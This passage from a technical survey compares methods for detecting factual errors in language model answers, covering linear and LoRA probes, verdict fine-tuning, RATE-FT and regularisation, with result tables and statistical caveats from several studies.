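Suppose the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the single-token penalties add up to 6.32, almost all of it from the three harmless tokens. The span-max penalty is only 0.11, because one high score is enough. For a correct entity, the highest score must be low, which means every token must have a low score.

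The researchers raise ω from 0 to 1 during training, so the single-token loss gives the probe plenty of feedback early on and the span-max loss later trains it to focus on the most informative token. On long answers, linear probes trained this way had an AUROC of 0.85 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 with Llama-3.3-70B. At a 10% false positive rate, they caught 59% and 65% of the errors, respectively. The researchers train their LoRA probes with the same loss.

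### What is the probe detecting?

A good score for a probe only shows that something in the hidden states correlates with the labels. That something could be whether the model represents a statement as true, how uncertain the model is, or an accidental pattern in the dataset.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe and a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that looks for a truth direction without labels. They report that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The tests used LLaMA 30B, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of the same work. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue on conceptual grounds that neither method is likely to measure belief, even if language models have beliefs. They don't claim that models lack beliefs, and they reject several arguments for that view.

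Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) also argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that existing methods make flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe with more than two classes.

For error detection, the signal has to work on new data, whether or not it deserves the name "belief". When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it seldom did better than a score based on token probabilities. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

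Part of what a probe detects is probably the model's uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained further probes to recognise different patterns among them. The probes could recognise questions that produced more than ten different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at recognising questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). So probes may share a weakness with sampling methods, which miss errors that the model keeps repeating.

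A probe may also rely on answer length and style. Suppose a model answers in three words when it has learned a fact well, and in two rambling sentences when it has not. Hidden states contain information about length, so a probe could get a good score by flagging long answers. It would then fail on a dataset where correct answers are long.

### Labels that make length useless

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) changed the labels to remove this shortcut. They used three small instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2-2b, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B) and sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA training questions. They counted an answer as correct if it roughly matched the reference answer.

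They then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and recorded the hidden state at that word. The probe has to predict whether the added word fits the answer:

| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 (fits) |
| Correct | False | 0 (does not fit) |
| Wrong | True | 0 (does not fit) |
| Wrong | False | 1 (fits) |

The training data contain equal numbers of all four classes. Even if most long answers are wrong, half of them are labeled 1 and half 0, so length alone doesn't predict the label. Neither does style, question difficulty or the added word alone. To check a new answer, a user can add "True" to it and read the probe's output as the probability that the answer is correct.

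The researchers compared this with a conventional probe that reads the last token of the answer and predicts directly whether the answer is correct. Both were neural networks trained only on TriviaQA. They also tested both on two other sets of questions, HaluEval and PopQA, without retraining. The AUROC scores were:

| Model | Test questions | Four-class labels | Conventional labels |
|---|---|---|---|
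| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

With Gemma and Llama, the conventional probe did better than the four-class probe on TriviaQA and worse everywhere else, as we would expect if it had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, because its four-class probe was well ahead even on TriviaQA. The two probes also differ in both their labels and the token they read from. Bhandari and colleagues point out that a conventional probe at the added word would separate the two effects.

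PopQA asks about obscure people and things, often with ambiguous names, and the models frequently replied by asking which one the user meant. These clarifying questions made up 22% of Llama's replies and 16% of Qwen's, but only about 1% of their replies on TriviaQA. The automatic matching counted them as wrong answers although they contain no factual error, which may have lowered the scores.

The probes also depend on the added word. When the researchers applied the four-class neural probes to the last token of the answer, with no word added, Gemma's probe still had an AUROC of 0.70, but the other two did no better than chance.

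A neural probe could still exploit length by learning how it combines with the added word. If long answers are usually wrong, then "False" usually fits a long answer and "True" usually fits a short one, so length and the added word together predict the label even though neither does alone. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their neural probes may be doing something like this. The better results on HaluEval and PopQA are some evidence against it, but length and correctness could be linked in all three datasets.

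### Is one direction enough?

A linear probe works well only if correct and wrong answers differ along a single direction in the space of hidden states. Two experiments from 2026 came to opposite conclusions about this. Aiersilan compared linear and neural probes on three models and four datasets, and the scores were within 0.01 AUROC of each other in all 12 combinations. Bhandari and colleagues found neural probes ahead by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA with all three of their models. The experiments had little in common:

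| | Aiersilan (June 2026) | Bhandari and colleagues (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 to 8 billion weights, stored in 4 bits each | 2 to 3 billion weights |
| Source of the answers | The benchmarks | The models themselves |
| Label | Is the answer true? | Does the added word fit? |
| Token | Last token of the answer | The added "True" or "False" |
| Training examples | About 280 per dataset | 643,000 to 1.22 million per model |
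| AUROC, linear | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| AUROC, neural | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.76 |

A neural probe had little chance to do better in Aiersilan's tests. On HaluEval, both kinds of probe scored at least 0.997. The prompts there, unlike those used by Bhandari and colleagues, included a passage of relevant information, so the probes could detect a mismatch between the passage and the answer. Another dataset had 400 statements built from only 78 facts, so the same facts must appear in both training and testing. A neural network with a million adjustable numbers is also unlikely to learn subtle patterns from 280 examples. The result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with wrong answers that resemble common human errors, is more informative. Scores there were between 0.90 and 0.93, and the neural probe led by at most 0.01.

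Bhandari and colleagues designed their task to be difficult for a linear probe. Suppose the hidden state represents a correct answer as c = 1 and a wrong one as c = −1, and the added words "True" and "False" as t = 1 and t = −1. The word fits when c and t are equal. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, ac + bt. The sums are a + b and −a − b when the word fits, and a − b and −a + b when it doesn't. Both pairs average zero, so no choice of a and b puts both fitting cases above both of the others. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already combined the two pieces of information in its hidden state, whereas a neural probe can combine them itself.

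Bhandari and colleagues did rule out one other explanation, that they had fitted the linear probes badly. Their best linear method, linear discriminant analysis, takes the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes and gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for other reasons. Estimating that variation takes a lot of data, and using the full training set instead of 20,000 examples closed 41% of the gap to the neural probe for Llama and 25% for Qwen. Standard corrections for estimation error then changed almost nothing, so estimation error does not explain the rest of the gap.

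The neural probes also did better than the linear methods on new data in five of six cases. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the simplest linear method, the difference between the two averages, scored 0.67 and the neural probe scored 0.57. That method scored close to chance on TriviaQA validation data (0.54), so it may have been detecting something specific to PopQA, such as the requests for clarification.

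To test how many directions the signal needs, the researchers reduced Gemma's hidden states from 2,304 numbers to the 64 directions that capture most of their variation, then retrained the neural probe. It kept 85% of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 256 directions, it lost nothing on PopQA. The information that helps with obscure subjects is apparently spread across more directions, which a test on familiar trivia would not reveal.

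Suresh and colleagues used models' own answers, as Bhandari and colleagues did, but labelled them only as correct or hallucinated. For each of five models, they compared linear and neural probes on the last layer, and the average AUROC over three datasets differed by at most 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the four-class task, rather than the use of models' own answers, explains much of the neural probes' lead in Bhandari and colleagues' study. Model size could also play a part, though the difference was small even for a model with only 2 billion weights.

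Liang and Wang trained linear and neural probes on entity labels and report higher AUROC for the neural probe on three of four test sets, including 0.95 against 0.90 on LongFact. But their AUROC and accuracy figures are identical in every row. These are different measures, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. So there is little reliable evidence that, with ordinary labels, a neural probe detects many more errors than a linear one.

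## How is a model fine-tuned to detect errors?

A probe uses the hidden states the model already produces, whereas fine-tuning can change them. The two main designs are verdict fine-tuning, in which the model learns to answer "True" or "False", and the LoRA probe. Both usually use LoRA.

### How LoRA works

A model computes its hidden states by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 new ones contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in every matrix and produces a second full-sized model.

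Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix W as it is and adding the product of two much thinner matrices:

new matrix = W + BA

A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns, where r is called the rank. At rank 8, A and B contain 32,768 numbers each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original 16.8 million.

For an input x, the output becomes:

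h = Wx + (α/r) × BAx

A condenses the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and B expands those eight into an adjustment to all 4,096 outputs. The constant α controls the size of the adjustment. Kapoor and colleagues use a rank of 8 and an α of 32, which multiplies BAx by four. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training changes only A and B, which together are often called an adapter.

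This works only if a low-rank update can capture the change the task needs. Hu and colleagues argued that it usually can, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose hidden states have 12,288 numbers. With a rank of 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

### Training the model to give a verdict

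The input for verdict fine-tuning is the same as for P(True), a prompt that contains the claim and asks whether it is correct. The target is the right verdict. For "Mary I became Queen of England in 1558", it is the word "False". The loss is the one that developers use to train language models in general, applied to the verdict:

loss = −ln p(correct verdict)

Suppose the untrained model gives a probability of 0.30 to "True", 0.60 to "False" and 0.10 to other tokens. The loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. The training program adjusts A and B to reduce the loss over thousands of such examples. If the model later gives 0.05 to "True" and 0.94 to "False", the loss on this claim falls to 0.06.

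The score is still P(True), which falls from 0.33 to 0.05 in this example.

The verdict words can vary. Kapoor and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and offer the options "i" for no and "ii" for yes. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on prompts first written for untrained models. It removed the worked examples and the "uncertain" option, so the model had to choose between two verdicts. A model trained this way can still express doubt through a P(True) close to 0.5.

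### Training a classifier and the model together

Obeso and colleagues built a LoRA probe whose input is the user's request and the model's answer, exactly as the model wrote it, with no added question. A linear classifier reads each token's hidden state h from a layer near the end of the model and computes the probability of an error from w·h + b, as an ordinary linear probe does. The labels, loss and rule for scoring entities are also the same as for the researchers' linear probes.

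Training a linear probe adjusts only w and b, leaving the hidden state h fixed. Training a LoRA probe also adjusts the A and B matrices in every layer before the classifier, which changes h. If the original hidden states don't separate a wrong date from a right one along a single direction, the earlier layers can learn to produce states that do.

Kapoor and colleagues tested a similar design for whole answers. They attached a small neural network to the last layer to produce one probability for each answer. This let them compare a probe on fixed hidden states, the same probe trained with LoRA, and verdict fine-tuning.

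Verdict fine-tuning can only check a finished claim, because the claim goes in the prompt. A LoRA probe that scores every token can flag a wrong name or date while the model is still writing, but only if the adapter is active then.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a method between a linear probe and a LoRA probe. Training adds vectors to the input that act like words in a prompt but can take any numerical values. These vectors change the hidden states that a linear probe reads, without changing the model's weights. The method detected errors better than ordinary linear probes on trivia, maths and medical questions similar to the training data.

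### Does the training target matter?

A classifier has to learn its weights from scratch, whereas a verdict uses the output layer that the model already has. It isn't obvious which is easier to train. The most careful comparison comes from a different task, prompt safety, which means deciding whether a user's request is safe or unsafe. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a small language model with 400 million weights on the same 29,095 requests, varying what it had to produce. They repeated each kind of training 9 to 15 times with different random starting points. These are the average results with LoRA:

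| What the model learned to produce | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A label from a classifier | 78.0% |
| A verdict in words | 78.7% |
| A verdict, then the same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% |
| A verdict, then a reason written for some other request | 80.3% |
| A verdict, then a reason written for another request with the same label | 81.1% |
| A verdict, then a reason written for this request | 82.7% |

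The classifier and the plain verdict did about equally well, with a difference of 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.1). Adding a reason after the verdict raised the score by 4 points. The reason came too late to affect the verdict during the test, so it helped only by changing the weights during training.

A larger model wrote a one-sentence reason for each request after seeing the correct label. The fixed sentence was about as long as an average reason but brought no gain, so extra length alone does not explain the improvement. Reasons taken from other requests produced 42% to 60% of the improvement, so the rest apparently depends on information about the specific request.

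The 4-point advantage may overstate the benefit. When Alderete and colleagues retrained the verdict-only model at half the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, its score rose by 1.7 points. They did not retrain the version with reasons at the lower rate. If doing so would not have improved its score, the advantage would be about 2.3 points.

The experiment also tested whether LoRA loses accuracy by training so few weights. Adjusting all the model's weights scored 2.7 points higher than LoRA when the model gave only verdicts, but the two methods scored the same when it also gave reasons.

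These results may not carry over to factual errors. The wording of an unsafe request usually shows why it is unsafe, but nothing in "Mary I became Queen of England in 1558" shows that the date is wrong. Explaining that error requires a fact from outside the sentence.

### RATE-FT: adding explanations and questions

Qin and colleagues tried this with factual claims. Their method, RATE-FT (Rationale and Auxiliary Task Enhanced Fine-Tuning), makes two additions to verdict fine-tuning.

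The first is a rationale after the verdict. When the researchers labelled their claims using Google Search, they had the model explain whether the search results supported each one, and they reuse these explanations as training text. For the claim about Mary, the target might be "False. Mary took the throne in July 1553, after the death of Edward VI." Because the verdict comes first, the finished detector needs to produce only one token, so checking a claim takes no longer than with plain fine-tuning. Prompting a model to reason before its verdict is slower because it has to write the reasoning every time.

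The second addition is a set of question-answering examples made from the same claims. The model turns the key information in each claim into a question and adds the correct answer with a new explanation. The answer comes from the claim itself if the claim is true, and from the rationale if it is false. For example, the false claim about Mary might become "When did Mary I become Queen of England?", with the answer "1553". The researchers then train the model on the verdicts and the question-answering examples together.

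With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both additions raised balanced accuracy:

| Test claims | Plain verdict fine-tuning | With rationales | With rationales and questions (RATE-FT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 76.1% | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| Biographies | 78.2% | 79.4% | 80.9% |

RATE-FT also gives the model more text to learn from, which alone could explain the gain. To check this on LongFact, the researchers first had GPT-4 paraphrase the claims, which gave plain fine-tuning about as many examples as RATE-FT. Plain fine-tuning's score rose only from 76.1% to 76.8%. They then halved the data for RATE-FT, so that it had about as many examples as plain fine-tuning, and it still scored 78.5%.

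Qin and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the question-answering task. The tests show that the number of examples is not the main cause, but they don't isolate the effect of the questions, because the paraphrased version also lacked the rationales. A version with rationales and paraphrases but no questions would have been a better comparison.

The test set is also small, with about 271 claims, or 10% of the 2,711 LongFact claims. If true and false claims were equally common, the full gain of 3.5 points would correspond to nine or ten claims, and the 1.4 points from rationales to about four. The researchers report one score for each version, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. In the prompt-safety experiment, scores from repeated runs of the same verdict training had a standard deviation of 2 points.

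The overall gain is more convincing than the split between its two parts, because the gain appeared in every comparison. RATE-FT beat plain fine-tuning by 2.7 points on biographies, and by 2.6 to 3.2 points on LongFact with three other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

It is unclear whether RATE-FT makes the model better at judging claims or just teaches it some of the facts in the test. The question-answering examples contain correct answers, and long answers often repeat a fact in several claims. The researchers do not say whether they kept claims from the same answer together when they split the data into training, validation and test sets. If they didn't, a question about Mary's accession in the training data could help the model judge a related claim in the test.

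### When the adapted model also writes the answers

Unlike a linear probe, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, an adapter trained to detect errors changes the hidden states that the model also uses to predict its next word. The detection loss does nothing to preserve the quality of those predictions.

Obeso and colleagues found that training a LoRA probe without any safeguard made Llama-3.1-8B worse. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. They also had GPT-4.1 compare the adapted model's answers to difficult requests with the original model's. The adapted model won 35.9% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

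The usual safeguard is to add a second term to the loss, a technique called regularisation:

total loss = (1 − λ) × detection loss + λ × regularisation loss

The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. The researchers tried two versions of it. One is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the training text. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones:

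KL = Σ q(v) × ln[q(v) ÷ p(v)]

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, p is the original model's probability for v, and q is the adapted model's. Suppose the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the adapted model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. The divergence would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

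| Detector | KL divergence | MMLU accuracy | Comparisons won | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (original model) | 0 | 70.9% | 50.0% | 0.854 |
| LoRA probe, no regularisation | 0.105 | 63.4% | 35.9% | 0.894 |
| LoRA probe, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 67.4% | 34.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA probe, next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 72.1% | 47.2% | 0.888 |
| LoRA probe, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 67.6% | 32.5% | 0.894 |
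| LoRA probe, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 71.2% | 52.8% | 0.890 |

With a KL penalty at λ = 0.5, MMLU accuracy returned to its original level and detection AUROC fell by only 0.004, a tenth of the LoRA probe's lead over the linear probe. Giving the next-token loss more weight did not reliably keep the model close to the original, and the researchers suggest the model may have overfitted to the training text.

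The 52.8% win rate does not show that the adapted model writes better answers. When the penalty made up 99.99% of the loss, which should leave the model almost unchanged, the win rate was 46.3%, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

Most of the detection scores that Obeso and colleagues report come from LoRA probes trained with the next-token loss at λ = 0.01. The results with the stronger KL penalty are more relevant to anyone who wants to use the same model for both detection and writing. They also measured detection on text that the original model wrote. An adapted model writes somewhat different text and may make different errors, which is another reason to keep it close to the original.

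Some changes to the answers may be welcome, as Obeso and colleagues found a few examples in which lightly regularised models were more cautious. When asked for the name of a referee, Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave the wrong one. With the adapter, it still gave a wrong name but added that it couldn't confirm the name. The researchers saw this only when they attached the classifier to the last layer, and they describe the evidence as anecdotal.

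*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) reports a similar effect for a related task, answering questions from supplied documents. When models were trained to write answers and detect unsupported content at the same time, the hallucination rate of Llama-2-7B fell from 57% to 13%. Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. About half of the questions had no answer in the documents, and the trained model declined 45% of all questions. Training on correct answers alone, without the detection loss, did not bring the same improvement. With Qwen3-4B, joint training detected unsupported content almost as well as training for detection alone, with AUROCs of 0.927 and 0.931. However, a model can avoid unsupported statements by sticking to the supplied documents, whereas without documents it has only what it learned in training.

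### Regularisation and calibration

A penalty for moving away from the original model during fine-tuning can also improve the detector's own probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues found that, averaged over six models, adding the penalty lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the penalty must mainly have made the probabilities more realistic. It may have done this by keeping the model from becoming too sure of its verdicts on the training examples.

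The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, although the researchers call it a KL penalty in their results. To compute it, they average the two models' probabilities, then take the mean of each model's KL divergence from that average. They apply it only to the answer's tokens. Plain KL divergence did not work as well in either direction.

They also use a simpler correction called temperature scaling. After training, they divide the model's raw scores by a number T, chosen to give the best-calibrated probabilities on 2,000 held-back examples. If the raw score for "correct" is 2 points above the score for "incorrect", the probability of "correct" is 0.88 before scaling. With T = 2, the gap shrinks to 1 and the probability to 0.73. The order of the answers stays the same, so this improves calibration without affecting AUROC.

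### Switching the adapter off

The adapter damages the model's writing only if it is active while the model writes. LoRA leaves the original weights intact, so a system can keep the adapter's matrices, A and B, separate and use them only for checking. The original model writes the answer, the system splits it into claims, and the adapted model judges each one. Qin and colleagues recommend using their detector this way. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator who has merged the adapter into the weights to save time can still restore the original model by subtracting BA.

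This solves the problem when the text is already finished. It doesn't suit a detector that has to flag errors during generation with almost no extra computation, because the original model's hidden states do not include the adapter's changes. The adapted model would have to process every token again, either afterwards or alongside the original. A KL penalty is therefore most useful for live detection with a single model.

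Kapoor and colleagues would also prefer one model that can answer questions and estimate its own accuracy without switching weights. They expect such a model to be difficult to train, because training changes its answers and the labels for its old answers no longer apply.

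## Which method does best on the same data?

Qin and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues each compared several methods on the same data, and a form of fine-tuning did best in all three studies. Its lead over a probe was small in the study by Qin and colleagues and clearer in the other two. Scores from separate studies can't show which method is best, because the studies use different models, questions and labelling rules.

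### Claims from long answers

Qin and colleagues compared the widest range of methods. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the LongFact prompts, then used Google Search to label the claims in its own answers. The researchers used 70% of the labelled claims for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. Even the prompting methods used some labels, because the researchers chose each method's threshold using the validation claims.

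The probe, the fine-tuned model and P(True) all used the same prompt, so they differ only in what happens after the model receives it.

The researchers ran the same comparison on biographies. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Method | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, with 20 further answers | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| P(True) | 69.9% | 72.3% |
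| Probe | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Verdict after reasoning | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Verdict fine-tuning | 76.1% | 78.2% |

On 100 true and 100 false claims from LongFact, these scores correspond to about 60 mistakes for P(True), 51 for the probe and 48 for fine-tuning.

Asking the model to reason before its verdict did as well as the probe on LongFact, without any training. This did not carry over to biographies, where reasoning was 2.2 points behind the probe. It was also behind with the three other models that the researchers tested on LongFact:

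| Model | P(True) | Verdict after reasoning | Probe | Verdict fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 73.2% | 76.8% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 61.8% | 64.1% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 75.5% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Only comparisons within a row are fair, because each model wrote and labelled its own claims. Mistral may score low because it is a poor judge, because its errors are harder to spot, or because it mislabelled more of its claims.

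Across the five comparisons, the probe beat P(True) by an average of 5.2 points and fine-tuning beat it by 6.8. So the probe achieved about three quarters of the improvement while leaving the model's weights alone. Fine-tuning's lead over the probe was 1.7 points on LongFact with Llama-3-8B, 1.2 on biographies, and 1.2, 2.4 and 1.4 with the other models. (RATE-FT, the researchers' extended version of fine-tuning, scored higher still in all five.)

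### Could the small lead be chance?

The answer depends on the size of the test set, which is unclear. Qin and colleagues write that LongFact gave them "2,711 factual and hallucinated claims". The test set has about 271 claims if this is the total, or about 542 if it is the number of each kind.

The pilot sample suggests the larger size, in which 2,711 counts only the false claims. The pilot produced 223 false claims from 200 prompts. At that rate, all 2,280 LongFact prompts would produce about 2,540, which is close to 2,711. If 2,711 were the total and half the claims were false, there would be only about 1,360 false claims.

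The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the researchers drew a different set of test claims. For a balanced accuracy p on n claims, half of them true, it is roughly:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.75, this gives 2.6 points for 271 claims and 1.9 points for 542. The 1.7-point lead on LongFact is smaller than either, and amounts to about five claims out of 271, or nine out of 542.

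This calculation treats each score separately, but both methods judged the same claims. Claims that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. When the scores are close, the standard error of that difference is about √(d ÷ n), where d is the share of claims that only one method gets right.

Qin and colleagues do not report d, the share of claims that only one of the two methods gets right. If d were 15%, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 2.4 points for 271 claims and 1.7 for 542. With 542 claims, the methods would differ on about 81. Fine-tuning would be right on 45 of those and the probe on 36, a split that could easily happen by chance.

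Fine-tuning's lead in all five comparisons is better evidence. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, fine-tuning would win all five about 3% of the time. But the comparisons are not fully independent, since four of them use the LongFact prompts. Claims from the same answer may also be easy or hard together, which would make the test sets less informative than their size suggests.

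Scores can also vary between training runs, but the researchers report only one score for each method. Alderete and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2 points between repeated runs. They used a much smaller model and a different task, but that deviation is larger than fine-tuning's lead over the probe in four of the five comparisons.

A weakness in how the researchers built the probe would have affected all five tests, so repeating the comparison can't rule one out. The results are therefore good evidence that this kind of fine-tuning beats this kind of probe by a point or two, but weaker evidence about probes in general.

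The lead over P(True) is much less likely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning beat P(True) by 5.6 to 9.0 points, and the probe beat it by 4.2 to 6.6. However, some of this lead could come from the labels, because the same process produced the training and test labels and made the same kinds of mistakes in both. If the labelling model tends to reject claims about obscure people, a trained detector can learn to do the same and score higher for it. P(True) isn't trained on the labels, so it can't learn this tendency from them.

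The order of the probe and the reasoned verdict is the least certain part of the LongFact ranking. The reasoned verdict led by half a point in the main test, but the order reversed in a further test, where the researchers let each method pass uncertain claims to an external tool and counted those claims as correctly judged. The probe then scored 81.1% and the reasoned verdict 80.4%, while fine-tuning stayed ahead at 82.4%. These scores partly reflect how many claims each method passed on, which the researchers don't report, but the half-point lead in the main test evidently means little.

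### Exam questions with and without options

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the gap between probing and fine-tuning depends on the kind of question. They tested six models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. The models answered questions from the MMLU exam in two forms, multiple-choice and open-ended (without the options).

The researchers trained their three detectors (a probe, the same probe with LoRA, and verdict fine-tuning) on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 other datasets. They compared the detectors with P(True), stated probabilities and a sampling method, which draws ten answers and measures the share of their combined probability on answers that match the main one. For multiple-choice questions, they also used the probability the model gave its chosen option.

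On multiple-choice questions, the probe alone beat the methods that need no training. On open-ended questions, good results required changing the model's hidden states through LoRA, and posing the task to the model as a natural-language question also helped. Kapoor and colleagues present these scores in charts, with no table of exact values for the probe, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gap.

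Their probe may have gained little from access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers. The researchers also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to summarise a text. On open-ended questions, these classifiers did about as well as the probe without access to the hidden states.

Even the weakest fine-tuned detector, Llama 2 7B, separated right from wrong open-ended answers better than any prompted model, including larger ones such as Llama 3. Each model judged its own answers, so the tests differed somewhat, but greater general ability did not make up for the lack of training on labelled examples.

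The order of the prompting methods differed from the one Qin and colleagues found. Stated probabilities, which were close to guessing on LongFact claims, ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as the weaker trained detectors, but they were badly calibrated even after temperature scaling. The sampling method was well calibrated but very weak at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users who need realistic probabilities might therefore choose a different prompting method from users who need a list of the most suspect answers.

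Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement about stated probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues asked for the probability that the model's own answer to a question was correct, whereas Qin and colleagues showed the model an isolated claim. The two groups also used different models and scores.

Grading open-ended answers is another source of error. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare each answer with the reference answer. On five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from a human grader's by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The average difference was 16.8 points when they searched each answer for the text of the reference answer, and 4.5 points when GPT-4 did the grading. Some of the labels in the open-ended test are therefore wrong, which limits the score that any detector can reach.

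### Names, dates and other entities

Obeso and colleagues found a larger gap between a linear probe and a LoRA probe. Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the detectors on about 25,000 labelled answers written by five models, including these two, and tested each detector on answers from its own model.

There were four main test sets. LongFact provided 1,000 prompts for long answers, and HealthBench provided 1,500 medical ones. TriviaQA tested short answers, and 500 problems from MATH tested mathematical reasoning. HealthBench and MATH were not used for training.

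The researchers compared the probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty: token entropy, semantic entropy and perplexity, which measures how improbable the chosen token was. To apply semantic entropy to an entity in a long answer, they gave the model the text up to that entity and had it continue ten times. These are the AUROC scores:

| Test set and model | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
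|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
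| MATH, 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The LoRA probe has the highest score in every row. On LongFact, it leads the linear probe by about 0.04 with both models. For the 8B model, this means the LoRA probe rates a correct entity as more suspect than a wrong one in 10.6% of pairs, compared with 14.6% for the linear probe. At a 10% false positive rate, the LoRA probe catches 68% of errors with the 8B model and 72% with the 70B model, while the linear probe catches 59% and 65%.

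The probes also have their clearest advantage over the uncertainty measures on long answers. On LongFact and HealthBench, no uncertainty measure exceeds 0.76, while the linear probe is always above 0.85. The uncertainty measures are much more competitive on short answers. With the 8B model on TriviaQA, entropy beats the linear probe, 0.938 to 0.918. At a 10% false positive rate, entropy catches 86% of the errors and the linear probe catches 76%.

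The choice of trivia questions probably helped every method. Obeso and colleagues had each model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, which removed the borderline cases. Selecting questions this way doesn't make entropy reliable in general, however. The 70B model's trivia questions were selected the same way, and entropy still scored 0.106 below the linear probe on them.

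Semantic entropy also scores higher than the linear probe on MATH with the 8B model (0.852 to 0.845), but the difference is too small to matter on 500 problems. The LoRA probe scores higher than both.

The linear probe beats the LoRA probe on one measure, recall at a 10% false positive rate. On MATH with the 70B model, it catches 69% of the errors and the LoRA probe catches 65%, although the LoRA probe has the higher AUROC. Recall is calculated only on the problems the model got wrong, so if there were 100 of these, the difference would be four problems.

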